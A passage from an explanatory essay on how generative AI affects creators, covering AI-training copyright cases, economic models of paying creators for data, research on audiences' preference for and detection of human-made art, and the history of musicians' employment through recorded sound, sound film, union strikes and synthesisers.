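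Authors Alliance also worries about what else the rule would cover. Kang (2026) reports in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* that the group told a New York court that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". Chhabria's answer to that worry is that no other use of copyrighted work comes close to language models in its power to flood a market. But he did not say how many competing books would turn ordinary competition into a legal harm.

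Rights holders have since won money and an important appeal, though apparently on other grounds. Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought but that downloading pirated copies was not fair use. The case ended in a $1.5 billion settlement, which Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, says a court approved in July 2026. On 29 September 2026, a federal appeals court rejected a fair use defence by Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal material to build a rival research tool. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, considers the decision a bad sign for companies that make generative AI. By Mills's account, the decision depended on the existence of a market for licences, and Chhabria had refused to count harm to that kind of market.

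The New York case combines lawsuits against OpenAI. In autumn 2026, supporters of both sides filed briefs on whether OpenAI's training was fair use. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argued that markets for training licences already exist and that unlicensed training harms them. Authors Alliance asked the court to reject the dilution argument, and Kang counts 55 other outside parties that joined in.

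### What happens when companies pay for training

Chhabria expected AI companies that lost such cases to find a way to pay copyright holders. Whether payment would protect creative work depends partly on who sets the price. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) considers a market with one AI company and many creators. The company first offers each creator a price per unit of effort, and the creators then decide how much effort to put in. The company trains a model on the results and earns more if the model's answers are more accurate.

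Suppose, using invented figures, that each hour of an original writer's effort adds $100 to the model's value. Her first hour costs her about $1, her second about $2 and so on, because she gives up increasingly valuable uses of her time. The best outcome for society is 100 hours, because any further hour would cost more than it adds. But to get 100 hours, the company would have to pay her $100 an hour and would keep nothing. At $50 an hour, she works 50 hours and the company keeps $50 for each, or $2,500 in total. At $40 or $60, it would keep only $2,400. So it offers $50 and gets half the effort that would be best for society.

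The shortfall is smaller for creators whose work resembles everyone else's. One more similar article adds little once the company has plenty, so even the best outcome for society requires little effort from each creator. The company also gains less by cutting back, because the value of the next article rises quickly when there are fewer. In a very large market of similar creators, each makes about 79 percent of the effort that would be best for society. Original creators' effort falls further short, a difference Dai and colleagues call the "originality penalty". The term doesn't mean that original creators get a lower price for their work.

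The shortfall may also grow as models improve. If ordinary creators rely more on AI, their work becomes more alike and less useful for training. A company that has to offer everyone the same price will then lower it, and original creators may leave. Dai and colleagues call this the "curse of precision". They acknowledge that the effect would not drive out original creators if the company could pay them a separate price.

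These results depend on the AI company being the creators' only customer. In the model, creators make no effort when the company can take their work for free, but a real novelist would still have readers. The model's definitions of good and original work also suit reference books better than fiction. It counts work as good if it helps an AI find the best response to a request, and as original if it lacks the habits and biases that other creators share.

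Dai and colleagues propose an organisation that bargains for all creators together, much as ASCAP and BMI collect royalties for American songwriters. It would pay creators for their effort plus a fixed sum based on what they contribute. This works in their model because the organisation knows how original each creator is. In the model by Ai and colleagues, by contrast, a data broker who agrees a contract with the platform before learning creators' costs makes no profit and leaves both the platform and society worse off.

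Paying creators can also increase displacement by AI. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a stock-picture site like Shutterstock, which sells creators' pictures alongside an AI trained on them. The model has two creators, one better than the other, and customers with varied tastes. The platform decides whether to offer AI and whether to pay for training data, then sets its prices. The creators decide whether to stay and, if the platform pays, whether to let it train on their work. A creator who leaves takes her training data with her. Customers choose last.

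Creators receive 30 percent of the revenue from their own pictures in one of the paper's examples. If the platform pays for training, they also split 30 percent of the AI revenue equally. Scaled to 1,000 customers and prices in dollars, the example works out as follows:

| | Before AI | AI, no payment for training | AI, with payment for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers of the better creator | 425 | 349 | 75 |
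| Customers of the weaker creator | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Customers of the AI | – | 602 | 925 |
| People who buy nothing | 450 | 0 | 0 |
| Price of a creator's picture | $2.75 | $3.51 | $6.25 |
| Price of an AI picture | – | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Better creator's income, before costs | $351 | $367 | $904 |
| Weaker creator's income, before costs | $103 | $52 | $763 |

When the platform doesn't pay creators for training on their pictures, it has to protect the weaker creator's sales. If she couldn't cover her costs, she would leave, and the AI would get worse. So the platform keeps creators' pictures cheap enough for some customers to choose hers. Once she receives a share of the AI revenue, she will stay even if she sells nothing. The platform can then raise the price of creators' pictures and steer customers to the AI, even though the AI is no better or cheaper than before.

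Both creators earn more when the platform pays for training, although the weaker one has no customers left. Customers are worse off, because creators' pictures cost more and the platform charges AI users the most they are willing to pay. The platform's profit falls from about $4,290 to $3,890 in this example, so it would pay for training only if it had to. Demand also grows, since three-quarters of the AI's customers in the middle column bought nothing before.

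The creators' gains depend on their receiving the same generous share of AI revenue as of their own sales, and on their being able to withdraw their training data. If a platform could use old pictures forever, whether or not it paid for them, it would have less reason to protect creators' sales. Luo and colleagues leave open whether creators would keep making new pictures once their income came mainly from training.

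### Changing how platforms divide the money

A platform can change how it pays without waiting for a court. It could leave AI works out of the royalty pool, which would restore human creators' $1,000,000 in the earlier example, but only if it could identify those works reliably. It could also divide each subscriber's fee among only the works that subscriber played. Suppose one subscriber pays $10 and plays 100 human songs, while another pays $10 and plays 900 AI tracks. A shared pool gives human musicians a tenth of the $20, or $2, while separate division gives them the first subscriber's full $10. Separate division helps less if the same people listen to both kinds of music.

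Chaimanowong proposes a bonus that doesn't require the platform to know how a work was made. In the model, the platform announces the bonus before each creator chooses to make something by hand at a cost, use AI for free or make nothing. AI produces some kinds of work much more often than audiences want them, so parts of the market get too much work while niches get too little. A bonus based on the kind of work and what else is available can encourage more people to make valuable work by hand. It can also raise the platform's profit, because a better mix of works keeps its audience more engaged.

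The proposal relies on people having little control over what the AI gives them. In the model, a creator who uses AI gets a random work from the AI's usual range. If she could ask for the kind of work that earns the bonus, she could collect the bonus without making anything by hand. Users of the music generator Suno can already make requests as specific as trap with a sitar.

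## The view that people will pay for human origin

Dilution hurts a musician less if her audience cares who made the music. A listener who wants a song by a person, and will pay more to get one, won't accept a machine-made one instead, however many there are. On this view, human origin stays scarce even when generative models make songs, pictures and texts abundant, because the models can't supply it. People will therefore pay more for it as other things get cheaper.

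Thompson makes this case in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* (January 2026), a reply to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the economist Philip Trammell. They had argued that once AI and robots can replace all labour, those who own the most capital will end up owning almost everything. Thompson thinks people would still have work, since others will want things because a person made them. He says "uhm" and gets facts wrong on his own podcast, but thinks this does no harm because listeners come for one particular person's views. He expects high-quality AI art to make human art more desirable, and doubts that anyone will impress a lover with flawless robot-made goods.

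Thompson also returns to his point about common ground, which a podcast can create because a large audience hears the same episode. But a machine-made song that everybody had heard could create it too, since the advantage comes from reaching many people at once. He expects people to keep gathering around other people, though he offers little evidence beyond the App Store rankings, where OpenAI's Sora had fallen to 59th place, behind at least ten social apps built on people's own posts.

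Thompson makes his living from writing and podcasting, and he admits that his optimism may be self-interested. He is encouraging his daughter to pursue art, and he is also working hard to build up capital for her.

### Why richer people might buy more from people

In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas of the University of Chicago's business school explains in economic terms why people would pay for human origin. He begins with Starbucks. Coffee is easy to automate, and the company spent several years automating more of the work before deciding this was a mistake. It now hires more baristas per shop and has brought back ceramic cups and handwritten notes.

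The general argument assumes that AI can make standardised products, or commodities, very cheaply. Households can then buy what they bought before and have money left over, so their real income rises. As people get richer, they spend a growing share of their income on certain goods, which economists describe as having a high income elasticity. Imas expects these to be mostly goods and services whose value comes partly from the person who provides them, such as music lessons, tailored suits and live performances. He calls this the relational sector.

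Consider a household with $1,000 a month. AI halves the price of commodities, while lessons and concerts cost the same as before (the figures are invented):

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on commodities | $800 | $600 |
| Quantity of commodities, compared with before | 100% | 150% |
| Spending on lessons and concerts | $200 | $400 |
| Share of budget spent on lessons and concerts | 20% | 40% |

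The household's old purchases would now cost $600, so its income goes about two-thirds further. It buys 50% more commodities, yet spends a smaller share of its budget on them.

Baumol's cost disease reinforces the shift. The economist William Baumol pointed out that performing a string quartet takes four players as long as it did two centuries ago, while factories need far less labour to make the same goods. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, and if people still want to go, concerts take a larger share of their spending. Economists usually regard this as a problem for orchestras' budgets, but Imas regards it as a solution to unemployment, because spending and jobs grow in the sector that is hard to automate.

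He is probably too confident about what those jobs will pay. Orchestras had to raise wages partly because musicians could earn more elsewhere as other work became more productive. If AI does that other work, musicians lose that alternative, and people who have lost their jobs may start giving music lessons too.

The historical evidence fits the first part of the argument well. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent do now, although Americans eat more. The economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, whose work Imas relies on, attribute over three-quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. Rich households also spend differently from poor ones. In 2022 the top fifth of American households by income spent about 4.3 times as much overall as the bottom fifth, but the ratio was much higher for restaurant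 meals, entertainment and education.

Imas argues only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of the economy. Labour's share of total income may still fall, perhaps a long way, as owners of land, energy and computing power collect more of it. His argument works best for rich countries, where rising incomes can pay for the change. Countries that make commodities for richer ones face a more worrying future. The argument also depends on people having money to spend. In an earlier essay, Imas described how demand could collapse if displaced workers had no income and the owners of capital already had everything they wanted.

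A long reply under the essay, evidently by Trammell, raises a harder objection. Rich people have spent more than poor people on human performers since the Dark Ages. People today are hundreds of times richer than people were then, yet they spend almost none of their income on human performers. Trammell's explanation is that new technology kept giving people other things to buy. A medieval lord who wanted music at dinner needed musicians, but a rich listener now can buy excellent loudspeakers. Advanced AI will also create new products, which Imas's model leaves out.

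In his essay, Imas thinks machine-made shirts and chairs displaced the work of craftsmen because most households were still too poor to care who had made them. He thinks demand for handmade goods may return once everyone can afford the basic product. He may be right, but he is predicting what people will want at a level of wealth nobody has reached. He is more convincing about teaching, care and hospitality, which together with other local services employ nearly 50 million Americans. But nurses and teachers are in the room with the people they help, while a novelist usually works out of her readers' sight and sells them copies, which are much closer to what Imas calls a commodity.

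### Exclusivity and aura

Imas thinks demand for human work will be hard to satisfy because much of that demand depends on what other people want. He follows the French thinker René Girard, who argued that people want things partly because others want them. With Kristóf Madarász of the London School of Economics, Imas tested a more specific version of this idea, that people value a thing more when others want it and can't have it.

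Chicago Booth describes an experiment in which 274 people who had just earned $15 in an unrelated study could bid up to that amount for a single custom-made T-shirt. When the researchers barred some people at random from bidding, the average bid from the rest almost doubled. The effect disappeared when they barred only people who had shown no interest in the shirt. There was one T-shirt in every case, so a smaller supply doesn't explain the higher bids. In *Superiority Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, Imas and Madarász model an object's value to its owner as her own enjoyment of it plus a second term, which is larger when somebody who can't have it would have enjoyed it even more.

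In his essay, Imas reports later work with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for physical art prints. The descriptions varied in how much AI had been involved and whether there was one copy or many. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of human-made prints but only 21 percent to the value of AI-generated ones. Imas thinks people regard anything AI makes as reproducible, even if the seller says there is only one copy.

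The two percentages measure how much value exclusivity adds, not whether bidders preferred human prints when both kinds were plentiful. Exclusivity is also easier for a painter to sell than for most musicians or writers, because a streamed song or a paperback is never the only copy.

Imas connects this result to Walter Benjamin, the German critic who argued in the 1930s that mechanical reproduction destroys the "aura" of a work of art. A painting has aura, roughly, because it is one particular object with its own place and history. Digital Native's *The Work of Knowledge in the Age of AI Reproduction* applies the idea to the art market and predicts a premium for anything "human-made". The comparison is awkward for most modern culture, though. If reproduction destroys aura, records, films and photographs lost it long before generative AI, and a studio album has no more of it than a generated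 one.

People who care who made an album must have another reason. Arielli (2024), in *Made by and for humans?*, suggests that they value effort. Buyers see a handmade vase as evidence of the hours its maker spent on it and the years she spent learning, which is one reason they dislike factory vases with artificial irregularities. Dillion, Hester and colleagues (2026), in *The Psychology of Artistic Authenticity*, propose a reason that applies better to copies. In six studies, people found art more authentic when it seemed to reveal its creator's experiences, feelings and intentions. On their account, a replica can feel authentic because it can still convey what was on the artist's mind, and the same reasoning applies to a paperback.

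### Whether people can tell

A preference for human work can only guide people's choices directly if they know which work is human, and they usually can't tell by looking. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyses a test that a popular blog ran in autumn 2024. More than 11,000 readers looked at 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and judged whether a person had made each one. The median score was 60 percent, where guessing would give 50. The test used good examples of both kinds, since the human pictures were well-regarded works and the AI pictures came from people who make AI art. People might do better at spotting carelessly made AI pictures.

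Results for other media are similar. Chen and colleagues cite a survey of 3,002 people in three countries, most of whom were guessing when they tried to tell whether images, audio and text were made by people or by AI. In another study they cite, readers judged AI-written poems to be human-written more often than they did poems by famous poets.

People were also more likely to guess that a work was human-made if they liked it. Participants in the picture test judged their own favourite human-made 76.6 percent of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures human-made 54.6 percent of the time. The pattern was about as strong for AI-made favourites as for human ones, and it appeared for all 50 pictures. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment where 230 people rated ten poems before guessing who had written them. Each extra point a reader gave a poem on a seven-point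 scale raised the chance that they would call it human by 11.5 percentage points.

There are at least two ways to explain this. People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or they may take their enjoyment as a sign that a person did. Chen and colleagues can't separate the two with their data. Either explanation is unwelcome for an artist hoping to benefit from human origin, because when nobody knows where a work came from, people assume a person made whatever they like.

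Among the participants with the most negative opinion of AI art, 47 percent chose an AI-made work as their favourite, compared with 60 percent of those with the most positive opinion. In every group, between a third and two-fifths of participants chose an AI-made favourite and believed a human had made it.

Experienced judges have mistaken AI-generated images for photographs and photographs for AI-generated images. Arielli describes how Boris Eldagsen won a category of the 2023 Sony World Photography Awards with an AI-generated picture, then revealed what it was and refused the prize. Miles Astray won third place in the AI category of another contest with a real photograph of a flamingo. The organiser of an Australian competition disqualified Suzi Dougherty's real photograph because it looked "too perfect". Machines can also add the kind of imperfections that Thompson hopes people will value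 in human work. Arielli notes that honest writers may start avoiding words like "delve" so that nobody accuses them of using a chatbot.

### What people think once they know

Telling people that AI made something changes their opinion of it. *Beauty Is Human* reviews many experiments in which people saw identical works with different labels. People who thought AI had made a painting liked it less and found it less beautiful, profound and valuable. AI labels also made music less appealing and headlines less credible. In a meta-analysis of experiments published between 2017 and 2024, De Rooij found that the bias even affected how viewers perceived colour and brightness, as PsyPost reports. Readers in the experiment with Raymond Queneau's prose showed the same kind of preference.

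One possible reason, which Columbia Business School attributes to Rebecca Ponce de Leon and Mike White, is that people who believe a picture came from AI are less likely to reflect deeply on it, and so miss the sense of wonder that reflection can bring. This fits well with Dillion and colleagues' idea that people look for a mind in the work, since someone who thinks there was no artist has little reason to wonder what the artist meant.

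It is less clear whether the label "AI" lowers a work's value or the label "human" raises it. Yunhao Zhang and a colleague at MIT found that the human label raised people's opinion of a work and the AI label did not lower it, according to MIT Sloan. People who didn't know the source preferred the AI content. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* covers six experiments with 2,965 people and looks at estimates of price and labour as well as judgements of skill and creativity. Horton, whose work Columbia Business School summarises, found that people valued human-made art more highly when they saw it alongside AI art, but not when nothing reminded them of AI. Work that a person and AI had made together fell in between.

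If Horton is right, human origin is worth more when AI is more conspicuous, much as Thompson expects. Horton advises artists to remind buyers how much of the art on Etsy comes from algorithms. But the buyer also has to be comparing human work with AI work when she decides what to buy, and someone who opens a novel by her favourite author probably isn't thinking about chatbots.

The size of the effect also depends on what people are buying. *Why luxury brands are selling a future without AI* (Rahmanan, 2026) describes a 2025 study of advertisements for Chanel and Victoria's Secret. People were significantly less likely to click on the Chanel advertisement when told that AI had made it, but disclosure made no statistically significant difference for Victoria's Secret. In further experiments, the researchers traced this to effort. People associated luxury with effort, so they found a low-effort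 advertisement inauthentic for a brand whose prices depend on craftsmanship.

### What people pay

Most of these experiments asked people for opinions, which they could give without spending any money. In the survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a person than for comparable AI work. This figure is useful for measuring approval, but it is a poor guide to whether people will pay more when they shop.

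Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025) describes an experiment by Martin Abel and a co-author named Johnson in which everyone read the beginning of the same AI-generated story. Half knew that AI had written it, while the researchers misled the other half into believing it was by the writer Jason Brown. Readers who knew about the AI found the story less authentic and less evocative. The researchers then asked participants how much of their pay for taking part they would give up to read the ending.

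The two groups were willing to pay the same amount. Abel also found no difference in how long they spent reading or how much work they would do to reach the end. This was true even of the 36 percent of participants who said they valued human writing over AI writing.

The experiment tested only one kind of purchase, paying to finish a story the reader was halfway through. Those readers may have wanted to know the ending whoever wrote it, and they weren't choosing between a human book and an AI book. Horton's results suggest that such a choice would show a stronger preference for human work. Still, if readers think less of an AI story but spend no less time and money on it, their preference doesn't help a human writer competing with it.

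Auction results are mixed. In the Imas and Mandel auction, human origin made exclusivity more valuable. *The Creativity of AI* commissioned charcoal drawings of animals, simple logos and watercolour landscapes from artists, and used Stable Diffusion to make pictures based on them. Participants rated the AI pictures as more creative and bid more for the AI landscapes than for the human ones. In *Valuing AI Art*, Heinrich (2026) registered a more direct test for summer 2026, in which people would bid for artworks and for mugs with poems on them. Some bidders would learn that a person had made the artwork or poem, and others that AI had.

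Collectors can also want AI art when a person is attached to it. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (van Heerden, 2025) discusses Christie's first auction devoted to AI art, held in early 2025 despite protests from artists over the use of copyrighted work in training. The auction raised about $729,000. The buyers were paying for works by named artists who had chosen AI as their medium, and they may have valued a reputation or a story more than the absence of a machine.

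Some evidence from ordinary markets suggests that buyers prefer human work. CGTrader, an online marketplace with more than two million 3D models, began accepting AI-generated ones around the summer of 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that a year later, buyers still favoured models made by people. But the buyers include architects and game designers, who have to build things with the models. They may prefer human-made models only because AI-generated ones have faulty geometry, in which case the preference would disappear if the AI models became just as good.

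Some people do pay for work because of who made it, and they don't need a marketplace to do so. Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* notes that many artists, journalists and writers earn a living from supporters who could read or look at their work for free. These supporters usually know whose work they are paying for. Session guitarists and stock illustrators have no such following, even though their work is also made by humans.

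### When buyers have to take the seller's word

Buyers who can't tell whether a person made a work have to rely on what they are told, and the seller has a reason to lie. The economist George Akerlof analysed this kind of problem in 1970 with the example of used cars. De Cooman warns in *EU rules of origin, signalling and the potential erosion* that something similar could happen to art, where AI works sold as human-made could drive human works out of the market.

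Suppose buyers would pay $100 for a picture by a person and $20 for one by AI, but can't tell them apart. If half the pictures on sale are by people, a buyer might offer $60 for any of them. A painter who needs at least $70 per picture stops selling. With fewer human pictures on sale, buyers lower their offers, and painters who could manage on $60 leave too. In the end only AI pictures may be left, selling for $20, even though some buyers would have paid $100 for a picture by a person and some painters would have made one for $70.

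A label can prevent this without being perfect. If a share q of the pictures labelled "human" really are, a buyer should be willing to pay 20 + 80q dollars for one. The painter who needs $70 can stay in business as long as q is at least 0.625, which means up to three in eight of those labels can be false. But a more reliable label also makes cheating more profitable. At a q of 0.9, a labelled picture sells for $92, and a cheat who generates one for a few cents makes $72 more than an honest seller of AI pictures. Sellers of AI-written books have the same incentive to hide how they were made.

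Somebody therefore has to check whether a work is of human origin. Purdue University describes a proposal to use intellectual property law for this. If copyright were available only for work with enough human involvement, and customers could see which works had it, copyright would also certify that involvement. The proposal gives companies a strong reason to employ people, but a copyright office that can't detect AI use would have to trust applicants to disclose it.

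Sellers can also show how they made something. The luggage company Rimowa built a miniature world for its 2026 holiday advertisements, with puppets that took about 200 hours each, and then released footage of the more than 30 artists at work. The footage is persuasive partly because Rimowa has a reputation to lose. An unknown illustrator could film herself drawing, but a cheat could generate a similar film. Live performance is much harder to fake, which gives concerts an advantage over recordings that doesn't depend on the quality of the music.

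A "human-made" label can be true and still mislead buyers. TechRadar's *People are now paying real artists to recreate AI-generated art* reports on a practice known as "human washing". A person makes the picture by hand, but a machine may have come up with the composition. Buyers who value effort might not mind, but those who want to know what the artist had in mind have been cheated. Before anyone could certify work as "human-made", the term would need a more precise definition, which would either include or exclude work by the many people who use AI for part of a job.

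Arielli thinks audiences may eventually stop asking who or what made a work if AI becomes a normal part of making things and nobody can tell what it contributed.

Many people may never have cared whether a person made the content they use in the background. Someone who puts on quiet music while she studies, or needs a picture of a handshake for a slide, wants something that suits the purpose. On a subscription service, the listener can't pay extra for a human track, so she could only show a preference through what she plays, and a label on the track won't affect that choice if she never looks at the screen.

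Samuel Goldberg and colleagues studied an image marketplace where buyers did have this information. The site sold only human-made images until December 2022, when it began to accept AI-generated ones and required sellers to label them. The study covered more than 3.2 million images from 62,000 producers, most of them individuals or small firms. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the AI images drove out the less competitive human sellers, even with the labels.

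## What recording, synthesisers and streaming did to musicians' work

Optimists about generative AI often say that musicians have survived every new machine so far, and pessimists reply that cinema orchestras disappeared around 1930. Both are right, because music can survive while musicians lose their jobs. The Scientific American essay on rubbish and art credits Grub Street with building the first modern freelance economy for writers, but the growth of a trade tells us very little about how any particular writer got on. Music is a better test because musicians' unions counted their members, and sometimes their members' jobs, so the figures include players whom nobody remembers.

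### Recorded music and the amateurs

The phonograph and the player piano let people hear music at home without anyone learning to play it. John Philip Sousa, the American bandleader and composer, thought this would ruin the country's music. In *The Menace of Mechanical Music* (1906), he predicted that children would stop practising, amateurs would eventually disappear, and music teachers would then have nobody to teach. He wrote that families were already buying fewer of the cheaper instruments.

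Sousa admitted that he had a personal interest in the matter. Companies sold piano rolls and records of his marches without paying him, and a federal appeals court had just ruled that a perforated roll was not a copy of the sheet music. According to *John Philip Sousa and ‘The Menace of Mechanical Music’*, the essay was part of a campaign for the copyright revision of 1909, and Sousa's own band recorded widely. Amateur musicians did not disappear as he had predicted, but his complaint about payment was justified. Congress largely fixed that problem within three years, when the new law gave composers two cents for each roll or record.

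Records may have created more work for musicians than they took away until the 1930s, when radio stations began to rely on them. This is Leiter's judgement in *The Musicians and Petrillo* (1953), a history of the American musicians' union, and is not based on a count of jobs. He accepts that records replaced live players at some parties and celebrations, but says they also taught many people to enjoy orchestral music, and those people then wanted to hear it performed.

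### How sound film emptied the orchestra pits

Silent film created many jobs for musicians. Before it, most theatre work for musicians in the United States came from about 200 orchestras of around eight players each. Cinemas needed live music to accompany films, and by Leiter's account they increased the number of theatre musicians tenfold. Izod suggests in *Screen Tests* that British cinemas also hired players who would have lost work as music-hall audiences shrank.

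In 1926 Warner Brothers introduced the Vitaphone, which kept a phonograph record in time with the film. A year later Fox demonstrated a system that put the sound on the film itself. One studio orchestra could now accompany a picture in every cinema in the country.

Fifteen musicians at $60 a week each cost a cinema owner $46,800 a year, while sound equipment for a large cinema cost at most about $15,000. Leaving aside running costs, equipment that replaced the musicians paid for itself in about 17 weeks.

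| Year | Musicians working in US theatres |
|---|---|
| 1926 | 22,000 |
| 1929 | More than 19,000 |
| 1930 | Fewer than 14,000 |
| Most of the next two decades | About 5,000 |
| 1950 | 4,085 |

Many theatres couldn't dismiss their orchestras until union contracts ran out, which explains some of the delay before 1929. In a single year, theatre musicians' combined wages then fell from almost $1 million a week to less than $700,000. That works out at roughly $50 a week per player in both years, so nearly all of the loss came from dismissals.

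The Depression, which began in the same period, can't explain why the theatre jobs never came back, although it certainly made other work harder to find. Cinema audiences grew from 50 million a week in 1926 to 90 million in 1930, according to Local 802 AFM's *Music history musicians vs the talkies*. By 1950, after a long recovery, only 458 theatres employed musicians, compared with 4,000 cinemas earlier. Eighteen of those musicians were organists, although many cinemas had struggled to find enough organists in the 1910s.

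Sound film created some studio jobs for musicians. Leiter puts the number at about 200, which paid $500 a week and went only to the best players. The Auckland Star's *Talkie Victims* (1930) reported 400 studio musicians, whose performances cinemas repeated as many as 20,000 times. Even the higher figure replaces only about one in forty of the 17,000 theatre jobs that disappeared. Hundreds of musicians travelled to Los Angeles hoping for studio work, and many had to borrow money while they were there. Symphony orchestras could not absorb the displaced theatre musicians either. In 1926 orchestra managers struggled to hire good players away from theatres, but by 1929 they had twenty applicants for every vacancy.

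In September 1928 a press report from London, *Talking Films*, forecast that two-thirds of Britain's musicians would lose their work within two years. It expected another fifty thousand to lose theirs in America, more than twice the number who worked in theatres there. The British forecast was closer. Membership figures in Cloonan (2016), in *Negotiating needletime*, show the British Musicians' Union losing almost exactly two-thirds of its members, though over a decade:

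| Year | Members of the British Musicians' Union |
|---|---|
| 1924 | 19,753 |
| 1934 | 6,772 |
| 1944 | 10,181 |
| 1954 | 28,960 |
| 1964 | 35,596 |
| 1974 | 34,504 |
| 1984 | 37,637 |

Membership is only a rough guide to employment, since a player might stop paying dues but keep working, and many members had other jobs. Still, Scottish Left Review's *Music lessons for the movement?* reports that the union's historians blame the talkies for the collapse, which nearly bankrupted the union. Many orchestral players turned to dance bands in cafés, restaurants and ballrooms. University of Stirling Archives' *Dancers! Protest!* (2020) reports that they had to compete there with foreign musicians and non-union bands.

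### Three million coupons

The American union first tried to win over the audience. From 1929 it advertised against "canned music" in 798 newspapers and 24 magazines. Pessimists Archive's *When Hollywood Union Members Embraced Artificial Music* describes the advertisements, which showed a robot threatening classical ensembles. Readers could join a Music Defense League by mailing in a coupon, and more than three million coupons arrived. A New York newspaper asked six people whether they wanted cinema orchestras back, and five said yes.

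The campaign cost nearly $1 million over two years. Leiter thinks it slowed the loss of theatre jobs a little, but cinema owners considered their costs and kept the sound equipment. Posting a coupon was free, as is saying in a survey today that one would pay more for human work, and most of the public did not complain when the orchestras went. People went to the cinema more often while the orchestras were disappearing, but few could choose between the same film with and without live players, so the attendance figures can't show how many would have paid extra for an orchestra.

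### A strike against recording

Some union branches had wanted a more drastic response. The St. Louis branch argued that if musicians refused to record, there could be no sound films and the theatre jobs would return. Joseph Weber, the union's president, expected the studios to offer good players a guaranteed annual salary to leave the union, and thought many would accept. He also believed no union could hold back a new technology permanently.

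James Petrillo, who led the Chicago branch and later succeeded Weber, disagreed. He said that musicians, unlike the icemen replaced by refrigerators, had made the product that put them out of work. *The Silence Was Deafening* (Mars, 2016) quotes his complaint that in no other trade "does the workman create the machine which destroys him". Petrillo's members could do little about this through the courts, because a federal appeals court had ruled in 1940 that a bandleader's rights in a recording ended when the record was sold. Radio stations could then play it as often as they liked.

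On 1 August 1942 Petrillo stopped union members from making records. The record companies had stockpiled new recordings by their biggest stars and also reissued old hits. More than 70 percent of the public wanted the strike to end, and President Roosevelt asked Petrillo to call it off, but he refused. Decca had a smaller stockpile than its rivals and was the first of the large companies to settle. By 11 November 1944 all of them had agreed to pay the union a royalty on each record.

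The royalties went into a fund that paid unemployed musicians to give free concerts in parks, schools and hospitals. It collected about $4.5 million and paid 45,000 musicians an average of only $100 each. In 1947 Congress made it illegal for unions to collect money directly from employers for work that nobody had done, which ended the fund. After a second strike in 1948, the companies and the union set up a jointly run replacement, which still pays for free concerts.

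The first strike did not give radio musicians their jobs back, and it may have hurt the people it was supposed to help, though Mars, writing in the magazine of the union's New York branch, calls it an overwhelming success. Singers could go on recording when instrumentalists could not, and Mars thinks this helped Frank Sinatra and Bing Crosby displace the big bands. The bands had other troubles in wartime, so the strike was probably only one cause of their decline.

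### The British alternative

British musicians got a limit on airtime for records instead of a royalty fund. In 1935 the BBC agreed to pay the record companies £20,000 over three years for the right to play records for 14 hours a week. Broadcasters called this allowance needletime. The musicians' union wasn't a party to the agreement, but it had a lot of influence over the number of hours because both sides needed its members.

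The BBC's allowance had reached 162 hours a week across its main stations by the mid-1980s, at a cost of £5 million a year. In 1988 the competition authority found that the limits restrained trade, and the companies abandoned them. The limits had forced broadcasters to keep some live musicians for about fifty years, during which the BBC employed more musicians than any other organisation in the country. Cloonan and his co-author John Williamson doubt that work for musicians on British radio has improved since the limits ended.

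Both schemes worked because companies depended on musicians who belonged to a single union in each country. American record companies needed new recordings, and the BBC needed orchestras. The unions could bargain over how much work the technology replaced, or who shared the proceeds, only while they could withhold work the companies needed.

### One player who sounds like many

Recording lets one performance reach thousands of audiences, and a synthesiser lets one player supply the sounds of many instruments. The engineer Robert Moog began selling synthesisers in the 1960s, mostly to universities and a few enthusiasts. In 1968 Wendy Carlos released *Switched-On Bach*, an album of Bach played on a Moog, which became one of the best-selling classical records ever. The instrument could sound only one note at a time, so Carlos had to record each piece line by line.

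Pinch and Trocco recount in *Social Construction of the Early Electronic Music Synthesizer* that every commercial musician wanted a Moog synthesizer in 1969. Moog's New York representative sold forty large systems to commercial producers that year. When Moog took one of the synthesizers onto the *Today* television show, the electricians' and musicians' unions argued over who should switch it on.

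Session players, who earn their living playing on other people's recordings, worried that the synthesiser's imitation strings and horns would replace them. The American musicians' union negotiated a restriction that kept the Moog synthesiser out of commercial work for a time. Robert Moog complained that the union seemed to imagine it had a button marked "Jascha Heifetz" that would make it sound like the great violinist. The union eventually accepted that the synthesiser took skill and admitted its players as members, although other musicians distrusted them for years.

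The first boom ended in 1970, when the market for the large systems collapsed after other musicians had tried and failed to repeat Carlos's success. Moog had to sell his company the following year. The instrument became a fixture of pop music only in the early 1980s, when Yamaha and other Japanese companies made cheaper and more predictable keyboards. By 1990, synthesisers were a $3 billion business in the United States.

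### The British "ban" of 1982

In January 1982 Barry Manilow toured Britain with synthesisers instead of the orchestra he had used before. On 23 May the Central London Branch of the Musicians' Union passed a motion to ban synthesisers, drum machines and any other device that could recreate the sounds of conventional instruments. MusicRadar's *The day the loony musicians union tried to kill the synthesiser* reports that members were especially worried that technicians might replace the musicians in the pits of West End theatres.

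Opposition to synthesisers never became union policy, according to Cloonan, who worked from the archives, although the union is usually said to have banned them. Duxson (2022), in *The UK Musicians Union tried to ban synths 40 years ago today*, also reports that the motion to ban them never became official policy and that the national executive passed a much milder resolution in November, but still describes the union lifting the ban in the late 1990s. Some synthesiser players were annoyed enough to form a short-lived union of their own.

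### Who lost work to synthesisers

Union membership did not collapse as it had in the 1930s. The British union had about 3,000 more members in 1984 than in 1974. But this doesn't show that session players' work was safe, because a violinist could remain a member while getting half as many sessions, and new keyboard players could join while older string players left.

The amount of session work depends on two things:

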